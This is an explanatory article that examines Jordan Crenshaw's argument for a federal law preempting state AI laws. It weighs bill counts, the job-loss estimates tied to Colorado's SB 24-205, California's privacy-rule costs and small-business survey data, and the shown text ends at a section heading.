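# Jordan Crenshaw's argument against a patchwork of state AI laws

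## What does Jordan Crenshaw argue, and how many state AI laws are there?

Jordan Crenshaw is senior vice president of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the technology policy arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business. He argues that Congress should pass one national law on artificial intelligence that overrides the states' AI laws. The United States has no general AI statute, but state legislatures have passed laws on chatbots, deepfakes, health insurance decisions and the safety of the largest AI models. Crenshaw calls these laws a patchwork, meaning that they differ from state to state and apply to the same business at once.

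Jordan Crenshaw runs the daily work of C_TEC's policy team and manages a privacy working group in which nearly 300 companies and trade associations develop model privacy legislation, according to his U.S. Chamber of Commerce staff biography, *Jordan Crenshaw*. Earlier he practiced law and held posts in the Virginia Senate leadership and the state attorney general's office. He also lobbies in Virginia, where he registered on December 8, 2025, as a Chamber employee working on technology, privacy, AI and data centers, according to VPAP's public database entry, *Jordan Crenshaw* (2025). He still held his C_TEC post on August 5, 2026, when he signed the Chamber's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee.

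Crenshaw wants preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and lets states keep more protective laws. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal law does. Only ceiling preemption would achieve his aim, because he objects to the states with the strictest requirements.

State AI laws place duties on developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, which use those systems in their business. The small firms Crenshaw talks about are mostly deployers, such as a shop that buys a chatbot or a hiring tool.

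### The argument of November 2025

Crenshaw gave the fullest version of his argument in a November 18, 2025 article with Michael Richards, C_TEC's former executive director for policy. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) write that a firm operating in all 50 states is "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws," wherever it has its headquarters. On this view, Colorado's legislature sets terms for any Ohio company with customers in Colorado.

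Colorado is their main example. Its SB 24-205, which the legislature passed in 2024, set out to prevent AI systems from discriminating in consequential decisions, such as whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home or health care. They also object to CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, which they say turned a single line of the state's privacy statute into ten pages of rules on algorithms. And they mention a New York bill, then on its way to the governor, that they say "aims to hamper AI investment."

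Crenshaw and Richards next argue that a firm that wants to sell in every state has to absorb the strictest state's compliance costs and litigation risk, which they call an "interstate innovation tax." Richards (2025) had made the same point in June, arguing that small owners would spend on lobbyists and lawyers what they would otherwise invest, and that many cannot afford to. As a result, the argument goes, small firms use less AI. The example is a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand into another state, and the evidence is a Chamber survey in which a third of owners said they would scale back under rules like Colorado's and California's.

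Crenshaw and Richards then extend the argument from the coffee shop to the country. They say slower adoption means fewer jobs, less output and eventually the loss of the American lead in AI, so Congress should write a single framework. This step is the weakest, because the lead they describe in their opening paragraph consists of breakthroughs at leading technology firms, while the harm they document falls on businesses that merely use AI. Wide adoption may well help sustain a technological lead, at least through revenue, but they assert this connection without offering evidence.

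Crenshaw and Richards write that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws, and that lawmakers should keep passing targeted statutes like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against exploitative deepfake images. They seem to distinguish general laws that also apply to AI from broad laws written specifically for AI. This distinction is hard to maintain. For example, Crenshaw would keep the state privacy law that CalPrivacy's rules are based on, but the rules themselves are one of his leading examples of what Congress should stop.

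He says less about what the national framework would contain. In its *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce advises policymakers to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards, to resist "top-down, one-size-fits-all regulations," and to take a risk-based approach where gaps exist. So he wants a national rule that is light as well as uniform. In the same document, the Chamber asks for a national privacy statute with "strong preemption," so the state privacy laws that Crenshaw would leave in place would apparently last only until Congress passed its own.

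Crenshaw's argument has changed little over time. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) released its small-business survey in August 2025, he warned of a "fragmented regulatory landscape" and called for a single national framework. On December 11, in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) statement, he praised President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and asked Congress to make the policy permanent. The 2026 priorities include a request that Congress prevent states from "doing Congress's job" with laws that reach into other states. In March 2026, Crenshaw (2026) used stronger language, writing that "contradictory state laws" confuse small businesses.

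### One strict rule or many different ones

The complaint that state AI laws contradict each other is different from the complaint that they are strict. Some of a business's compliance costs arise because the states' rules differ, and a single national rule, however strict, would remove them. The rest come from how demanding the rules are, and would remain even if every state had the same rule.

Crenshaw and Richards's own premise suggests that the strictness of state laws burdens firms more than the number of laws does. If a national firm builds to the strictest state's rule and applies it everywhere, it runs one compliance program, and the other 49 states add little to the cost. A commentary in Fortune (2026) from the opposite camp makes a similar point. It argues that the states that have acted, led by California with SB 53, its law on the largest AI developers, increasingly set national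 standards, so the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality." Both sides think one state's rule can become the national standard, but they disagree about whether California should set it.

A firm can comply this way if meeting the stricter rule also meets the looser one, as is true of many of these laws. MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for clients, summarizes several pairs in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Nebraska forbids the agents who review insurance claims to deny care for lack of medical necessity based solely on an algorithm. Texas forbids them to let an automated system make the adverse decision at all. An insurer that puts a clinician's own judgment behind every denial satisfies both. Maine requires a business to disclose its chatbot where a reasonable customer might take it for a person, and Utah requires some licensed professionals to disclose AI unprompted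 and telemarketers to disclose it when asked. A company whose chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of every conversation should meet both states' rules.

In other areas, the states' requirements add up, and no one state is the strictest. Maryland adds performance reviews and audits to the rules on insurance reviews. Utah bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling users' identifiable health information, and California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. A firm can obey all these rules at once, but the differences between them cost it money. It has to combine the requirements, pay someone to track changes, and find out which laws cover its product. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, raised this last concern when he discussed differing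 definitions of AI products at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026.

"Contradictory" should mean that obeying one law requires breaking another, and examples of that are scarce. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Schruers offered one at the same panel. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. That conflict is real, but it comes from online safety law, not from the AI statutes on Crenshaw's list. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, warns that developers may have to follow one state's rules and leave another state. His examples are hypothetical, such as a firm whose California and Texas offices cannot share a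 tool, and he names no two statutes that force the choice.

On the panel, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress match the states' strongest protections in national law. That would remove much of the cost of divergence but keep all of the cost of strictness. Nothing Crenshaw has written suggests that he would accept this. Each of his three examples is a single state whose requirements he considers excessive, and the Chamber's estimates of lost jobs come from a model that applies Colorado's requirements to the whole country, which would involve no divergence. Engine, a startup advocacy group, objects more directly to divergence. Its *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes the central problem for startups as inconsistency among the rules rather than any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen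 states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

### How C_TEC follows the states

To support their argument, Crenshaw and Richards report that state legislators introduced over 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. Richards had put the figure at over a thousand in June, counting local measures as well. Neither article names a source or defines an AI-related bill. The number of bills matters to the complaint that state laws differ but hardly at all to the complaint about strictness, because if the strictest state governs, it makes no difference how many bills the others introduced.

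It is unclear whether C_TEC publishes its own bill tracker, but other organizations publish details of their tracking. The University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* uses about 128 keyword patterns to search every state's bills, and separates bills mainly about AI from those that address it as part of another subject, such as health care or hiring. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the bills in each state on which the group testified or wrote letters, with dates.

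C_TEC's contact with legislatures is documented mainly in letters. In February 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Arkansas Senate about SB 258. The letter's footnotes cite its small-business survey, its 2023 report on AI and an article by Crenshaw on what Congress could learn from state privacy laws.

The broadest effort came earlier, on November 29, 2023, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and state and local business groups from 29 states published an open letter to state leaders. They warned that a patchwork of state proposals would make compliance "complex and onerous, especially for small businesses," and asked states to study whether existing law left any gaps before writing new frameworks. They also urged states to use AI in government and to support computer science education. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state AI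 bills that year, and most of the patchwork developed after the letter. No Colorado chamber signed, and Colorado passed SB 24-205 the following spring.

### Counting bills and counting laws

C_TEC's figure for 2025 is about right for a count that includes all AI legislation. Using a list from the National Conference of State Legislatures, Wagener found 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted. He presents these as totals for 2025, but the list dates from July 10, before California enacted many more AI laws later that year. His table lists three enacted AI laws for California, while MultiState's November review lists eight, even though it counts only laws that impose duties on private firms.

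He also describes all of them as bills "to regulate AI," which is hard to accept. MultiState, whose total is almost the same, counts bills that set up study committees, fund AI education, protect a "right to compute" or deal with self-driving cars. Of the 136 laws it had found by November 21, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 placed mandates only on public bodies and another 26 contained no mandates. The remaining 26 put specific mandates on private developers or deployers. Fifteen of those were narrow rules for deployers in a particular trade or setting, such as Nevada's ban on letting AI make the final decision to shut off a utility in an emergency.

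Researchers who use narrower definitions get much smaller totals. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development or use of AI in *The State of State AI*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. They left out bills that mention AI in passing, updates to criminal statutes, and measures on elections, housing and public education, but kept rules for government agencies that would bind private vendors. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar number of bills with rather different content, including 53 on intimate or child abuse imagery and 33 on elections, in *How different states are approaching AI*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

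Critics have their own counts. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, draws on a Vanderbilt University database that includes everything and an International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) tracker that lists only bills that apply generally across the private sector.

| Who counted, and when in 2025 | Introduced | Enacted | What the count includes |
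|---|---|---|---|
| Crenshaw and Richards, November | over 1,100 | no figure | "AI-related" bills, undefined |
| CCIA, list of July 10 | 1,134 | 131 | Bills on the state legislatures' conference list |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 145 | Anything AI-related, including study groups and budgets |
| Winters and Weiland, Vanderbilt data, August 11 | 1,065 | 219 | All AI bills active in 2025 |
| Dawson and colleagues, June 27 | 260 | 22 | Brookings' selection, including elections and intimate imagery |
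| Gluck and colleagues, October | 210 | about 9% | Bills that could affect private AI development or use |
| Winters and Weiland, IAPP data, July | 56 | 6 | General rules for private organizations only |

Nearly all of the spread among the counts comes from their definitions rather than their timing. Dawson and colleagues found 22 measures passed by June 27, and Wagener found 131 on a list from thirteen days later. Even the counts that use broad definitions differ on how many bills became law.

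Businesses may watch introduced bills, but their compliance costs come from laws in force, which are modest in number. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws, enacted in 14 states over three years, that matter to private developers and deployers. Crenshaw is most troubled by "comprehensive" algorithmic discrimination laws. CSMaP (2025), a research center at New York University, found that legislatures had rejected or dropped all of the dozens of such bills introduced that year. Crenshaw and Richards acknowledge that New Mexico and Virginia turned such proposals down.

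By March 2026, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills in 45 states, more than in all of 2025. But Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 on data centers by July 1, slightly behind the previous year's pace.

The content of the bills also changed. IAPP (2026) found that proposals covering every sector had become even rarer, while more bills targeted particular harms in health care, mental health and employment. Connecticut, however, enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA had asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In May, Colorado repealed SB 24-205, which Crenshaw and Richards had used as their cautionary example, before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. LexBlog (2026) reported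 that in the same weeks Colorado's legislature also passed a chatbot bill and two bills on AI in health care, and Georgia enacted a chatbot law. A company that sells a chatbot nationally therefore has more separate rules to reconcile than it had when Crenshaw and Richards wrote.

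## What would strict state AI laws cost the economy?

Crenshaw and Richards's November 2025 article gives three estimates, all starting from Colorado's SB 24-205. It estimates that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 under the law. Applying the same requirements nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small firms' investment in AI. If productivity fell by 1%, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP. Economists assumed the inputs to the first and third estimates rather than measuring them. The source of the input to the second is unclear.

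### What SB 24-205 required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination and give deployers documentation on a system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell people in advance that AI would play a part in a decision about them. After an unfavorable decision, they had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. These deployer duties would have applied to a large property company that screened tenants with AI, but not to one that used AI only to send tenants reminders.

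Crenshaw and Richards say the law concerns discrimination against "forms of political expression." The statute's definition lists age, race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits, plus any other class that state or federal law protects, but it does not name political expression.

### The 40,000 Colorado jobs

The Colorado figures come from an August 2025 study by the Common Sense Institute, a research organization that calls itself non-partisan and a voice for free enterprise. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) uses REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. The user enters a change, such as higher costs in one industry, and REMI estimates how prices, investment and employment respond. A job loss "in 2030" is the difference between employment in that year with the law and without it.

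Young and colleagues modeled a 1% rise in production costs in six sectors where AI often informs consequential decisions. Their headline figure is the sum of the results they reported for each sector.

| Sector with a 1% rise in production costs | Colorado jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Health care | 13,300 |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 11,000 |
| Financial services | 10,000 |
| Insurance | 2,600 |
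| Education | 1,440 |
| Legal services | 1,000 |
| Total | 39,340 |

The entries are approximate, since the study gives them as "nearly" or "over" a round number, but they add up to its total of "roughly 40,000." The $7 billion is economic output, which is close to total business sales and double-counts goods that firms sell to one another. The loss of GDP, which leaves out the double counting, was a little over $4 billion.

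These results depend on the assumption that compliance adds 1% to a sector's production costs. Young and colleagues said they chose 1% because they wanted a conservative figure, had little data, and wanted to show that even a minimal burden could do significant damage, so the figure is an illustration. It applies to everything a sector spends. A hospital's production costs include its nurses, drugs and buildings, and compliance with an AI law would have to raise the total by 1%.

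That was probably not conservative for the sectors that contribute most to the total. SB 24-205 exempted many banks and health care organizations that were already subject to federal rules, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Young and colleagues still assumed higher costs across both sectors, which together account for nearly 60% of the estimated job losses.

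A smaller estimate in the same study starts from what companies actually spend on human resources, which averages $2,810 per employee, 8.4% of it on technology. Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise the technology spending by up to 10%, which comes to about $24 per employee, or $99.4 million across the state. Using the REMI model, they estimated that this would mean 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. The 10% is also a guess, and the estimate leaves out decisions about customers, patients and tenants, so the full cost would be higher. But this is the only part of the study that calculates a deployer's costs from a budget, and its job loss is about one twenty-seventh of the headline figure.

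The REMI model's results are almost exactly proportional to the user's inputs, so the model adds little certainty to them. When Young and colleagues cut the growth of AI jobs by 5%, 10% and 15%, it gave losses of 2,734, 5,468 and 8,206 jobs. If they had assumed that the law would raise costs by 0.1%, the headline figure would presumably have been about 4,000 jobs.

### From 328 jobs to 30,359

The estimates for AI developers vary even more. Young and colleagues drew on a 2018 study by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman, which examined venture capital after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. The smallest drop in venture investment they took from it was 17%. They expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026 and to attract $10,426 in venture investment for every $1 million of that growth, or $292 million in total. A 17%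 cut would remove about $50 million and leave the state with 328 fewer jobs by 2030.

They then replaced the 17% with 39.6%, the European study's figure for the drop in money raised per deal, and estimated a loss of 764 jobs. They called this scenario more likely. Finally, they assumed a cut of about 40% in the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth, which raised the estimated loss to 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP.

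The European evidence, as they describe it, does not support that last step. If startups raise less money per deal, it does not follow that growth will fall equally in a sector that produces a fifth of Colorado's GDP, most of which does not depend on venture capital in any given year. Crenshaw and Richards do not use the 30,359 figure, but others in the Colorado debate have cited it widely, usually without the two smaller figures.

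Young and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out most effects on consumers. These would include costs, such as higher prices, and benefits, such as a loan or a job that a faulty system would have denied. The study therefore estimates what the law might cost businesses and the economy around them, but cannot show whether its benefits would outweigh its costs.

### The Chamber's national figures

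To extend the Colorado study nationwide, the Chamber ran the REMI model itself, "drawing upon" the institute's methodology. Crenshaw and Richards report the results in two paragraphs, without the model settings, the industries affected or the yearly results. The Chamber does not appear to have published a fuller account, so outsiders cannot check its national analysis as they can check the Colorado study.

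The smaller estimate is hard to make sense of. Crenshaw and Richards attribute the possible loss of 92,000 jobs to a 0.17% slowdown in small firms' AI investment. If losses scale in proportion, as they do in the Colorado study, then small firms' AI investment would have to support about 54 million jobs, roughly a third of US employment, which cannot be right. Perhaps the 0.17% refers to something larger, such as all investment by small firms, or to a slower rate of growth that compounds over several years. The digits also match the 17% from the GDPR study, which may be a coincidence.

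For the larger estimate, Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects" a 1% decline in Colorado's productivity because of the law. But in a part of the institute's report that reviews other people's work, Young and colleagues attribute the 1% to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and describe its finding as "based solely on an empirical assumption." They then show what would follow if the same thing happened in Colorado, without projecting that it would.

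In the Florida study, *The $38 Billion Mistake* (2025), Longe assumed that strict AI rules would make businesses 1% less efficient and would also make individual workers less productive, high earners most of all. Longe then used a different model, the open-source OG-USA, to estimate an average annual loss to Florida of $38 billion and 54,000 jobs over ten years. Longe called the assumptions conservative but offered no measurement of how much any AI law had reduced productivity.

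Whether 1% is small depends on how much AI adds to productivity. Young and colleagues justify the figure by citing forecasts that AI adoption will raise productivity growth by between 0.1% and 1.5%, and they interpret the 1% as growth that would not happen. On that reading, a law about hiring, lending and similar decisions would cancel two thirds of AI's contribution under the most optimistic forecast, while under the most cautious one the loss would be ten times AI's entire contribution.

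The Florida and national results are also hard to reconcile. Longe estimates that Florida alone would lose $37.4 billion of GDP in 2030, 70% of the loss the Chamber reports for the entire country. Longe's figures imply nearly $700,000 of lost GDP per lost job, compared with about $75,000 for the Chamber's. Some of this gap must come from Longe's extra assumption about workers and from the choice of model. In REMI, lower productivity raises employment at first, because firms need more people to produce the same amount, and jobs disappear only later as business moves to more productive places. Because the two models' results for a 1% fall differ so much, they are weak support for any particular number of lost jobs.

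The Chamber's job estimate changed within months. In its 2026 technology priorities, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that state laws could cost "over $50 billion in GDP and a quarter million jobs." The GDP figure is close to the one in the November article, but the job figure is about a third of 713,000 and nearly three times 92,000. The Chamber gives no source for the job figure in the document.

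It also blames the loss on a "patchwork of sweeping laws," although the Chamber's run applied the same rules to every state. The run would have predicted the same losses if Congress had enacted SB 24-205 word for word as the single national framework.

### Colorado changed the law first

None of these costs will arise in the form the models assumed, because SB 24-205 never took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), another law firm's analysis, recounts how legislators postponed the original start date of February 1, 2026 to June 30 after failing to agree on amendments in a special session in August 2025. Governor Jared Polis then convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools. While the group negotiated, President Trump criticized such laws in a December executive order, and Elon Musk's company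 xAI sued to block Colorado's. The lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement because a replacement law was likely.

Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It removes the impact assessments, the risk management programs and the explicit duty of care. Deployers must still give notice before they use a covered system, and after an adverse decision they must let people correct their data and ask for human review. Most of its provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

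The new law is lighter for most deployers but covers some businesses that the old one did not. As Goodwin explain, it drops the exemptions for banks and credit unions, narrows the one for health care, and covers simpler software that the old definition of AI might have missed. It also no longer covers legal services, one of the institute's six sectors. An estimate for SB 26-189 would therefore need new inputs rather than a scaled-down version of the old totals. Arnold & Porter report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, raises many of the same concerns about the new version in its proposed policy statement of July 2026 and suggests that federal law may preempt it.

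### Did companies leave Colorado?

A law can do damage before it takes effect if companies expect it to hurt them. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) offered some evidence in April, when its foundation reported that 98 companies had left Colorado or chosen another state since 2019, 27 of them in 2025. The chamber blamed an "increasingly burdensome" regulatory climate. Shannon (2026), the founder of the Denver-based group AI Salon, went further in an opinion article, *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, and cited the report as a sign that SB 24-205 had helped start a "tech-exodus."

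The count cannot support that conclusion. It begins five years before the legislature passed the law and covers every industry. According to The Gazette (2026), the report lists business climate, taxes, regulation and the supply of talent among the reasons for moving, and notes that companies often do not disclose why. Texas gained the most from Colorado, with 21 of the 98. California came second, although Crenshaw and Richards treat its AI rules as a warning to the rest of the country.

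The Colorado Sun (2026) looked into individual cases and found that several were not departures over regulation. Leprino Foods, a Denver cheesemaker, had closed an aging plant in California and shifted production to Texas. Meyer Burger, a solar manufacturer, had canceled a Colorado Springs factory after a major customer went bankrupt. State officials responded with a list of 160 companies that had chosen Colorado since 2019 with the help of a tax credit and expected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. That is more than three times the 13,607 jobs in the foundation's report, though the officials were counting projected jobs and had their own reasons to choose a flattering measure.

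There is better evidence that the law worried technology firms. More than 230 local business and technology leaders, many of whom had opposed SB 24-205, signed an open letter that April saying that founders and investors now saw Colorado as less predictable. Governor Polis signed too, although the business news site PYMNTS reports that he also insisted "far more" companies were arriving than leaving. The signatories also complained about housing, land use and other issues, so the letter can't show how much of the harm came from this one law.

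### The $600 billion estimate

The largest number in the preemption debate comes from CCIA economist Trevor Wagener, who estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and assumed that the Treasury would collect 17.3% of the gain. But he credits to preemption the entire gain that Penn Wharton expects from AI, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws stayed in force.

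The other $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts, on the assumption that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20%. CCIA separately estimated about $204 billion in extra tax revenue over ten years, using a different forecast of AI's effect on productivity. Both totals are mainly estimates of how valuable AI will be, so they are little help in judging what state laws would cost.

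### Would state laws weaken America against its competitors?

Crenshaw's argument ends with American leadership in AI. On the same subject, CCIA writes that preemption would help the United States "beat China in the AI race," but it offers no evidence beyond the claim that state laws slow adoption.

SB 24-205 shows why the connection is loose. It applied to any developer doing business in Colorado, so a Chinese company selling hiring software there would have had the same duties as an American one. It protected only Colorado residents, so it would not have governed an American company's sales in Europe or Asia. It also did not limit the size or capability of the models developers could build. State laws could still hurt American developers indirectly if customers at home bought less AI, leaving developers less money for research. That is plausible, but neither the Chamber nor CCIA estimates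 the lost revenue, which would be needed to show that the effect is large enough to matter.

The GDPR is the best real example of a technology law discouraging investment. Young and colleagues report that monthly venture deals in the European Union fell by 17% to 26% compared with the United States, and that the average deal raised 34% to 40% less. They also cite a study in which the number of new mobile apps entering the market fell by half. These findings deserve weight, but the venture study covers only the GDPR's first months because it appeared in the year the law took effect.

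They are awkward evidence for Crenshaw, however, because the GDPR is a single regulation for the whole European Union that replaced differing national privacy laws. If it drove investors away, it did so because it was demanding, and having one rule for the entire market did not prevent this. The European experience supports a light national law over a strict one, but it gives no reason to think that uniformity alone would protect investment.

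Evidence from US states would be more useful, but two publications from the preemption debate do not supply it. A 2025 paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases its argument for restraint on existing research about regulation and innovation in general. TECNA, an association of technology councils, found that AI-related venture investment totaled $560 billion between 2019 and August 2025 and reached all 50 states. Investment continued while legislatures debated hundreds of AI bills, but few broad AI laws were in force during those years, so the total cannot show whether such laws are harmful. A proper test would compare investment and hiring in similar states before and after one of them began to enforce an AI law. Colorado could have provided such a test from June 30, 2026, but the earliest it can now do so is 2027, for a different law.

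## How heavily do state AI laws fall on small businesses?

Crenshaw's claim that small firms suffer most starts from a sound economic point. Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed, because a lawyer who reads a statute and drafts a notice charges about the same whether the client has 20 employees or 2,000. When the California Privacy Protection Agency, now CalPrivacy, finished its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits in 2025, it estimated that they would cost a covered small business $15,831 a year and a typical covered business $19,750. The small firm would pay 80% as much out of a much smaller income. For a company with $1 million in revenue, $15,831 is 1.6% of revenue, while for one with $100 million it is less than 0.02%.

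Lawmakers can exempt small firms from a state AI law, so how heavily the law falls on them depends on which firms it covers. Crenshaw says little about which firms these laws cover.

### What owners told the Chamber

Crenshaw's evidence about small firms' views comes from *Empowering Small Business*, a yearly C_TEC survey from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In an online poll in June 2025, Teneo Research asked the owners of 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees whether they worried that "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state would expose them to higher compliance and litigation costs. 65% said they did, up from 51% a year earlier.

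Because the statement combines three kinds of law, we can't tell from the answers which kind worried an owner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web summary, *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025), presents the 65% as worry about state AI laws, while the full report's recommendations present it as concern about state privacy laws. Crenshaw and Richards write of "conflicting AI laws," although the statement described the laws only as different. In Colorado, where SB 24-205 was then due to take effect, 76% agreed, even though the statement was about other states' laws. Colorado's owners may have been uneasy about regulation in general, or the high figure may be chance, since the sample averages only about 76 firms per state.

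Teneo also described possible AI rules to the owners it surveyed. The rules would require businesses to disclose their use of AI, assess its risks, explain to customers how it could affect them, and have people oversee consequential decisions. Fewer than a third of owners said they were well prepared for such rules. Teneo then asked owners how the rules would affect their use of AI and let them choose more than one answer.

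| Effect of the described rules | Share of owners |
|---|---|
| Our use of AI would get more expensive | 33% |
| We would use fewer types of AI platforms | 29% |
| We would use AI for fewer tasks | 28% |
| We would be less likely to use AI | 21% |
| None of these | 6% |

Crenshaw and Richards report that one-third of owners would "scale down AI use" and that another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. But the 33% in the chart is the share who expected higher costs. The error probably makes their case look weaker than it is. If the chart shows every option, at least 40% of owners must have said they would cut back on platforms or tasks, because only 6% chose "none" and at most 54% chose either of the other two answers.

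These owners were predicting how they would respond to strict rules, not to rules that differ between states. Survey wording can also inflate such predictions. The Connected Commerce Council, an advocacy group, reports that 59% of small and midsize firms would have to abandon AI tools if "costs or regulatory burdens" increased, but that question combines regulation with ordinary price rises.

Owners' actual use of AI is more reassuring than their predictions. In the Chamber's surveys, the share using generative AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, while worry about state laws grew. Few broad AI laws were in force, so the increase shows only that the prospect of regulation did not stop adoption. The 58% figure is probably too high for small businesses in general. In the 2025 sample, 37% of firms used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform, which suggests that the online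 survey attracted owners who like new technology.

The firms that have not adopted AI are better evidence for Crenshaw's argument. Among them, 28% gave legal or compliance concerns as a reason in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. More cited the quality of the tools (33%) or the cost (30%), and some of the legal concerns may have been about copyright or confidentiality rather than state AI laws. Still, these owners were explaining a decision they had already made. All these answers predate Colorado's rewrite of its law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still citing the 2025 edition in February 2026, in comments on an Oklahoma privacy bill.

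### Whom California's rules cover

Crenshaw and Richards write that California's new rules will cost small businesses in the state "nearly $16,000" a year. That number comes from CalPrivacy's estimate of $15,831 for small businesses covered by the rules, but most small businesses are not covered. Crenshaw and Richards also extend the cost to the 29.2 million small businesses outside California, which they say must absorb it "just to operate in all markets."

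The California Consumer Privacy Act, on which the rules are based, covers a for-profit company doing business in the state if it has annual revenue above a set threshold, buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The revenue threshold rises with inflation, and the California Privacy Protection Agency put it at $28 million in its estimates. In its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the agency counted 52,326 covered businesses in California, of which between 6,915 and 27,659 are small. Companies in other states are covered only if they do business in California and meet one of the same criteria.

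Even a covered small business may pay much less than $15,831. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the package's estimated cost, and many small firms will not need one. According to JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*, a business needs an audit if it makes more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Other businesses need one only if they have more than $25 million in revenue and handle either data on at least 250,000 consumers or sensitive data on at least 50,000. CalPrivacy's total of $4.8 billion over ten years averages about $9,200 a year across covered businesses of all sizes, so the $15,831 seems to describe a small firm that must meet most of the requirements, including the audit. Firms with less than $50 million in revenue have until April 2030 to certify their first audit, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California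 Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The rules on automated decisions, the part about AI, make up only 9% of the cost. CalPrivacy expects them to apply to 5,233 firms and cost $448 million over ten years. That averages about $8,600 a year per firm, which would be a real expense for a small company. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost at "over half a billion dollars" without giving a source or a time period. Crenshaw may distrust the official numbers. In comments that June (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025), he and a colleague argued that an earlier agency figure of $143 million was much too low.

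The local coffee shop in Crenshaw and Richards's article would almost certainly not be one of them. The Chamber's survey report profiles a real coffee shop, Henry's House of Coffee in San Francisco. Its owner uses ChatGPT and Shopify to improve marketing, and used ChatGPT to help design a device that sprays water on coffee beans to prevent static. Even if the shop grew past $28 million in revenue, these uses would not fall under the automated-decision rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision about a person, such as whether to hire them.

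Crenshaw and Richards also object that companies must let consumers opt out of automated functions, "functionally breaking" the services. But the final rules allow a company to decline to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output and has the authority to change the decision.

CalPrivacy's documents do support Crenshaw on some points. The agency acknowledged that its rules may send some business to competitors in other states and that high initial costs will temporarily discourage other investment. It estimated that the whole package would eliminate 92,000 jobs in 2028 and create 358,000 by 2037. Crenshaw and Richards also give an estimate of 92,000 for a nationwide version of Colorado's law, but they attribute it to the Chamber's own REMI run, so the match may be a coincidence.

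The agency expects the package to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all of it from preventing cybercrime losses. It did not put a dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules. Its cost figures are partly guesswork. When it narrowed the rules in 2025, it cut its ten-year cost estimate from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, relying on its staff's "knowledge and expertise" to judge how many hours of work the changes would save.

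### Colorado drops its small-firm exemption

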